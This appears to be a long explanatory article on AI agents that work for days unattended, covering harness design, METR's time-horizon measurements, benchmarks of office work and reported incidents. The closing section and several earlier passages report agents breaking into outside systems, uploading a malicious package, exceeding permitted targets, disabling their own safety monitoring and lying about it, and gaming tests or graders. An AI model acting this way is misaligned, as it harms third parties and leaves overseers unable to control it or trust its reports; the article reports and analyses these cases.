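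Programs can check an agent's work more reliably than models can. Carlini could use large collections of tests that people had written for other C compilers, and found that the tests had to be almost perfect, because the agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem. Near the end of the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests that stopped agents from submitting changes that broke existing code. Agents also have little sense of time and would have spent hours running the whole collection, so the harness offered a quick option that ran 1% or 10% of it. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could notice new failures, but the samples differed between agents so that together they covered the whole collection.

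The strictest checkers are programs such as Lean, which accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows. But Lean can't check whether the theorem is the one somebody wanted proved, and software tests likewise miss whatever nobody thought to measure. Carlini's compiler passes 99% of the tests in most collections, but even with all its optimisations on, it produces less efficient programs than GCC does with all optimisations off.

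### Getting out of a dead end

Early agents often repeated an action that had just failed. METR's researchers read the records of unsuccessful runs and found that a later model adapted to mistakes much better than a 2023 version of GPT-4. Harnesses help by storing the project in a version control system, which keeps every saved state, so an agent can abandon a bad idea and return to the last version that worked.

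An agent also has to decide when to abandon something that works but could be better. Anthropic had an agent design websites over 5 to 15 rounds of criticism, and told it to choose after each round between refining its design and trying a different one. For a fictional Dutch museum, the agent refined a dark, conventional page for nine rounds, then replaced it with a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could walk through. The last version was not always the best, which is another reason to keep earlier ones.

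Carlini's agents never produced 16-bit code that was small enough, and their fixes for other weaknesses often broke something else. The loop would have let them keep trying forever. A harness can limit the number of attempts and then pass the problem to a person, but it can't easily distinguish an impossible task from one that needs another day.

Sometimes the software that runs the agent fails instead. One agent accidentally shut down the program running its own loop. Anthropic's hosting service originally kept the event log in the same container (an isolated software environment) as the agent's workspace, so a crash destroyed the whole session. According to *The Agentic Runtime*, Anthropic has since separated them. The harness now treats a crash as a failed action, starts a new container and continues from the log.

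### Sixteen agents and one bug

Several agents can finish a project sooner than one if they can work on different parts of it. Carlini had agents coordinate through files, with no agent in charge. To claim a task, an agent added a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control system rejected the second claim, and that agent had to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged its work with the other agents' work and deleted the file.

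This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. Then the agents began to compile the Linux kernel, which is a single enormous task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it in their own ways and overwrote one another's changes, so 16 agents got no further than one would have. Carlini split the task with the help of GCC:

1. The harness chose a random selection of the kernel's files for the new compiler, and GCC compiled the rest.
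2. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its share correctly.
3. If the kernel failed, the harness gave some of those files back to GCC and tried again, to narrow down where the fault lay.
4. Each agent could then work on a different bug in a different file.

Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them required another method. The solution also depended on a finished compiler to compare against, which most new projects lack.

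Carlini gave some agents standing roles. One merged duplicate code, since models often reimplement existing functions. Another criticised the design, and a third maintained the documentation. Roles like these give agents work to do in parallel even when the main task has stalled.

### Questions that don't stop the work

An agent that never asks questions may build on a wrong guess, but one that stops to wait for an answer can lose a whole night of work. OpenAI says that Astra can ask the user a question in Codex while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes a sensible assumption where it can, but waits if the decision has serious consequences. In *Engineering the harness*, the software consultancy Thoughtworks similarly recommends that people confirm changes that are hard to reverse or that affect many systems. For smaller choices, it recommends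 that the harness record the default it used, so that somebody can find it later.

People can also review an agent's work between runs. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a computer that starts Claude Code five times a day to fix bugs and add features in eight software projects. The agent submits its changes as proposals, which Holloran accepts when there is time, and the next run starts from whatever has changed. This arrangement suits the agents in Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), which run indefinitely and have no final product to inspect.

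Both arrangements depend on somebody reading carefully. A wrong assumption that the agent records on Friday evening can spoil all the work that depends on it by Monday, and a reviewer who faces dozens of requests may approve them unread. Reading a 100,000-line compiler would take a person weeks. Carlini, who used to test software for security weaknesses, worries that programmers will release code because it passes its tests, even though nobody has checked it.

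### Limits on money and access

The compiler agents ran without asking permission for individual actions, so Carlini confined them to containers and gave them no internet access. The loop had no natural end, and the agents cost about $1,400 a day, so a project like this also needs a spending limit that the agents can't change. That limit doesn't prevent waste, because 16 agents cost as much when they overwrite one another's repairs as when they make progress.

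As in computer use, narrow permissions reduce the damage an agent can do. Thoughtworks gives no tools for changing files to an agent that only reviews code. Anthropic's hosting service keeps passwords and access keys outside the environment where the agent's code runs. An attacker who takes over that code through prompt injection therefore can't read them, but might still misuse the agent's access.

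Models also differ in how they respond to a limit. OpenAI tested whether a model would go beyond its permitted target when a security task was difficult or impossible. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. In another test, Astra never tried to get around a refusal by the automatic reviewer, even when OpenAI made the reviewer easy to evade. Staying within limits matters more the longer an agent works, because a small chance of overstepping at each obstacle adds up over thousands of steps.

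### Which parts of a harness become unnecessary?

Each part of a harness makes up for something a model does badly, so it can get in the way when the model improves. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* recounts that the resets Sonnet 4.5 needed were no longer useful with Claude Opus 4.5, which mostly did not rush to finish. For web applications, Anthropic replaced the resets with compaction in one continuous session. With Opus 4.6, it also stopped dividing the work into stages and had the tester check the program only once, at the end.

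Anthropic first tried to simplify everything at once, which made the results worse and left it unclear which parts mattered. It then removed one part at a time. It kept the planner, because without it the builder produced a program with fewer features. The tester was worth using only for work near the limit of what the model could do alone.

Even with a better model, users would still have to state their preferences, and the agent's owner would still need to limit its spending. Other requirements, such as keeping to a plan, writing useful notes and abandoning bad ideas, are skills that developers can try to train.

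### Why is long work hard to teach?

Ordinary text contains few lessons in these skills. A published compiler contains the code its programmers kept, but not the bad designs they lost time on and abandoned. Version histories record what changed but often not why. Such text also shows mistakes made by people, whereas an agent needs practice in recovering from its own. Reinforcement learning can supply that practice because it trains the model on its own attempts, and nobody has to write out an example solution for a month of work.

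Long jobs are hard to learn from because the reward comes late and rarely. Under DeepSeek's method, a model makes 16 attempts at each problem and learns nothing if all of them fail. If an agent gets 99% of its steps right and any wrong step fails the job, about eight of its 16 attempts at a 69-step job will succeed. On a 690-step job, each attempt has about a one in a thousand chance of success, so the chance that any of the 16 succeeds is only 1.5%.

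Long attempts also make training slow and expensive. If each of the 512 attempts in one of DeepSeek's training rounds were a project like Carlini's, the round would cost about $10 million at the prices Carlini paid and take two weeks. At that pace, all of R1-Zero's training would take 400 years.

Developers can make rewards more frequent by giving credit for parts of a job, as Sun and colleagues did with their programming puzzles. With a checkpoint every 69 steps, about half of the attempts at the long job would reach the first one and give the model something to learn from. But an agent can also learn to earn credit without getting closer to the goal, for instance by writing code that passes the first tests but has to be thrown away later.

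Another approach, described in *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026), is to work on one segment of the reasoning at a time and correct the faulty ones, so that a single mistake need not ruin a long attempt. This works only if the training software can identify the faulty segments, and a bad design decision is much harder to identify than an arithmetic error.

Finally, developers can train on shorter jobs and hope that the skills carry over. Some should, since an agent responds to a failing test in much the same way on the first day as on the tenth. Writing good notes for the next session matters only when a job outgrows the context window, but developers could train this skill on short jobs too, by shrinking the window so that two hours of work required several handovers.

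## How long do agents now work unattended, and how good is the result?

Researchers can test whether agents' skills carry over from short jobs to long ones by giving them jobs of many lengths and recording where they start to fail. METR, whose data Ord used, does this mainly with software tasks. It estimates that the leading agent of spring 2026 had at least a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two working days. Agents have since run for more than a week at a time, and a large group of them solved a famous problem in mathematics. On long office assignments, the best models still rarely produce work that a professional could hand in unchanged.

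### Timing people first

METR's method has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to complete a task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, somebody estimates the length.
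2. An agent attempts the same task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR repeats this for 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours.
4. It fits a curve that links the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.

The curve is logistic, which means that it falls in an S shape from 100% towards zero. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula. If t is the length of a task, h is the agent's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls, the chance of success is

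p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, the chance is one half. The agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length

h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimates a horizon of 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.6. With these values, the formula predicts:

| Time a person needs | Chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour 11 minutes | 80% |
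| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

The last row is an extrapolation, because none of METR's tasks takes a person more than 30 hours.

A time horizon does not show how long an agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. An agent can also run for weeks without doing a long task. If it solves 1,000 separate one-hour problems, METR counts that as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could have shared the work. METR's idea of a long task is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

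An agent that succeeds 50% of the time on tasks of a given length can still be consistent on many individual tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it passed about a third every time, failed another third every time and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which tasks an agent handles well can therefore rely on it for those tasks more than the average suggests.

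### From five minutes to 16 hours

In January 2026 METR re-estimated many of its results with a larger set of tasks. The table combines the new estimates with later ones for two Claude models. METR is 95% confident that the true horizon lies within the range in the last column.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
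| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The range for Opus 4.6 comes from Understanding AI, and the figures for Mythos Preview come from The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR calculated the first four rows before it corrected an error in March 2026. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

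The horizon grew almost 200-fold in two years, doubling about every three months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The uncertainty ranges are so wide that the latest gains are hard to judge. Opus 4.6 scored twice as high as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, but the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

The time horizon is much shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. On METR's older tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For Mythos Preview, METR's chart shows about four hours at 80%. An employer who can't accept one failure in five would have to give these agents even shorter tasks.

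METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 and had not added a newer model by mid-August. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd extrapolated this from Anthropic's internal index of its models' general capabilities. METR's set contains no tasks that long, so the estimate depends on an earlier trend continuing.

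### Why METR's scale ends at 16 hours

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of its tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for five of those. Five tasks take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so a new model that reliably passes one more of them than its predecessor has a success rate 20 percentage points higher at that length. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR called the task set nearly saturated and said that it needed longer tasks.

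The longest tasks are probably also shorter than estimated. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. With errors that large, the tasks with the longest estimates tend to be overestimated. Counting every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowers recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

The choice of tasks can matter more. Without METR's public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference comes almost entirely from a few machine learning exercises on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

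The shape of METR's curve also affects the horizons. The formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents sometimes fail those too. Fitting these failures makes the curve slope more gently, which stretches it towards longer tasks. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as passes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results had improved. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%, so the gap between the two may be smaller than in METR's main figures.

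Cheating can also inflate the results. An agent can satisfy the marking program without doing the work, as the compiler agents might have done when they got GCC to produce the code for starting Linux. METR has removed or rewritten tasks that were easy to cheat on. It uses models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. Suppose an agent honestly passes two of the five longest tasks, and the reviewers miss a false pass on a third. Its success rate at that length rises from 40% to 60%, crossing the 50% line that defines the horizon. One false pass among fifty short tasks would raise the rate by only two percentage points.

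The reviewers' job may be getting harder. The blogger Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

### What have agents produced in runs of several days?

The largest published run was in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. It proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and a computer program checked the proof. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. If all of them worked the whole time, that equals about 100 years of continuous work by one agent.

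The proof is correct, but there is a dispute over how much of the idea the agents found by themselves. OpenAI credits the solution to an internal model, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work Buckmaster had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

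In November Anthropic described an experiment in which one engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. Over eight days the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (agents that another agent starts and directs), which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the system starts on a laptop and has its own core, drivers for the disk, keyboard and network, permanent file storage, windows and an installer. The project is much broader than the compiler that 16 agents had built earlier in the year. But it may take months of use to learn whether the system loses files or lets in intruders, which a successful start doesn't show.

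A business takes even longer to judge. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick told Fable 5.2 to launch one that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and need no more than 20 minutes a month from its owner. According to One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the model screened 22 ideas and chose Prebid Brief, a newsletter that would tell equipment sales staff about park and water projects before public bidding began. The model read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues, and proposed prices and a marketing plan. That is impressive preparation from one instruction, but the hard part is getting people to pay for the newsletter, and Mollick's target allows a year to see whether they will.

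METR has tested what agents achieve on a fixed budget, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took them about 16 hours, worth about $2,500, and that they spent most of this time on ideas that failed. It then let six models work on the problem independently and spend up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise.

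At the volunteers' rate, $10,000 would have bought an improvement of about 4%. METR defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which an agent and a person get equal results. It ranged from $0 to $3,300 for the six models, and the agent is the better buy only below that budget. The estimate of what people cost is very uncertain, and stronger models have come out since.

### How do the same agents do at ordinary work?

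Most agents work alongside people who can step in. By mid-August 2026 OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of their own, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In November OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the agents completed research tasks on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
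|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates rose quickly, but they are much lower than METR's results would suggest. Fitting METR's curve to the October figures gives a horizon of about 2.2 hours at 50% and 16 minutes at 80%. These estimates are rough because the curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% figure lies well outside the range they cover. Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI at 80%, after raising the reported success rates to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. For Google, Naam's figure is about nine minutes.

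Part of the difference comes from whose working time METR and OpenAI count. METR's times are for people who are new to a project, such as freelancers or recent hires, and someone who knows the project well might finish up to ten times faster. Measured against someone that fast, Mythos Preview's four hours at 80% success would shrink to 24 minutes, close to the OpenAI figure. But the agents OpenAI used in October were newer than Mythos Preview and should have done better. Naam projects METR's trend forward to current models and finds horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, which is more than a tenfold difference in speed can explain.

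Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

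#### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own jobs

Epoch AI tested models on work its staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. It graded the results against its requirements for employees, and a score of 100% would mean it could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, October 2026).

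Most of the failures they describe are failures of judgement. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs never returned an answer. Astra then presented this as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one.

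In November Epoch repeated the test with six newer models, and none met the employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to improve a draft without outside help.

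The test slightly understates what agents can do for Epoch, because Epoch drops tasks once models can handle them. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch removed that task from the test and partly automated it in daily work.

#### Freelance projects and long assignments

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, including architecture, video, data analysis and web applications. People compare each agent's work with the professional's version and decide whether a paying client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more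 of the projects than earlier ones did.

Agents also score low on newer tests of office work when the whole assignment has to be right. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks that draw on several sources. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored highest but fully solved only 3% of them. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details they could find only by combining sources, so a busy manager would be more likely to let their mistakes through.

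In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a benchmark that covers 11 fields and by default allows eight hours per task. In one finance task, the model joins a fictional private equity deal and must find the facts it needs in about 2,000 files. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the best model completed 12% of the work overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Safety filters lowered some models' scores by blocking their work on security and biology, but the filters don't explain the zeros in finance and law.

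Agents do better on more limited tasks. One test consists of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK. If every question were equally hard, that would require 91% accuracy on each attempt.

### Why do proofs and office work come out so differently?

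An agent working on a proof can fail almost every time and still be useful, because a program can check its attempts and find a correct one. If each of 10,000 independent attempts has a 0.1% chance of being correct, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Real agents often share the same blind spots, so their chances are lower, but the failed attempts still use up only computing time. Somebody would have to read 10,000 drafts of an investment memo to find the good one, so an agent doing office work needs to be right nearly every time.

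Agents can also use the checker while they work. When a proof checker rejects a step, the agent can try something else, but nothing warns an agent that has overlooked a file in a private equity deal. Developers can use checkers to score attempts during training, so models have been trained far more on work that can be checked this way.

Office assignments also have many requirements, and small chances of error add up across them, as they do across the steps of a long job. This helps explain how the same generation of models can score 82% on Epoch's requirements and still fail every task.

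Some of the requirements never appear in the instructions. In March 2026, METR reported that the software project maintainers it asked would reject about half of the code changes by recent agents that had passed the automatic tests. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that in METR's own tasks, agents don't have to deal with other agents, rarely have to save resources and seldom face serious consequences for a mistake. Brand and Burnham (2026) make a similar point about tests of office work, including the Remote Labor Index, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect agents with higher scores to be more useful, but the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even very high scores would not show that an agent could do a whole job.

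Being able to check results reliably doesn't guarantee progress, though. The contest METR used has a precise measure of success, but the agents gained only about 1% over code that volunteers had already refined dozens of times. The agents could test every idea they had, but the project's maintainer found many of the ideas unoriginal.

### What have unattended agents done wrong?

An agent with internet access can harm people who aren't using it. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it about three months later. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

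In July OpenAI had what it calls the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models and data. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring. OpenAI also moved more researchers into safety work.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic blames both the error and the models, which it judged to have dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt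 by the models to conceal their actions in these four cases.

These incidents were partly the testers' fault, since a model falsely told that it is in a simulation has some reason to treat an attack as harmless. But agents will often receive wrong information about where they are or what they may do, and a careful employee who noticed signs of a real company's network would stop and ask. Anthropic describes what the models ignored but doesn't fully explain why.

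OpenAI described two more puzzling cases in October. Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them for safety, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), reports OpenAI's suggestion that the cause might be harmless over-persistence, in which an agent removes whatever seems to block its goal. That could explain why the agents weakened the monitoring, but it is less clear why one would lie about it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

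The false denial matters especially for long runs, because an owner who returns after a weekend can't read everything that hundreds of agents wrote and has to rely partly on the agents' own summary. If an agent can switch off the monitoring and then deny it, the owner needs a record that the agent cannot change.
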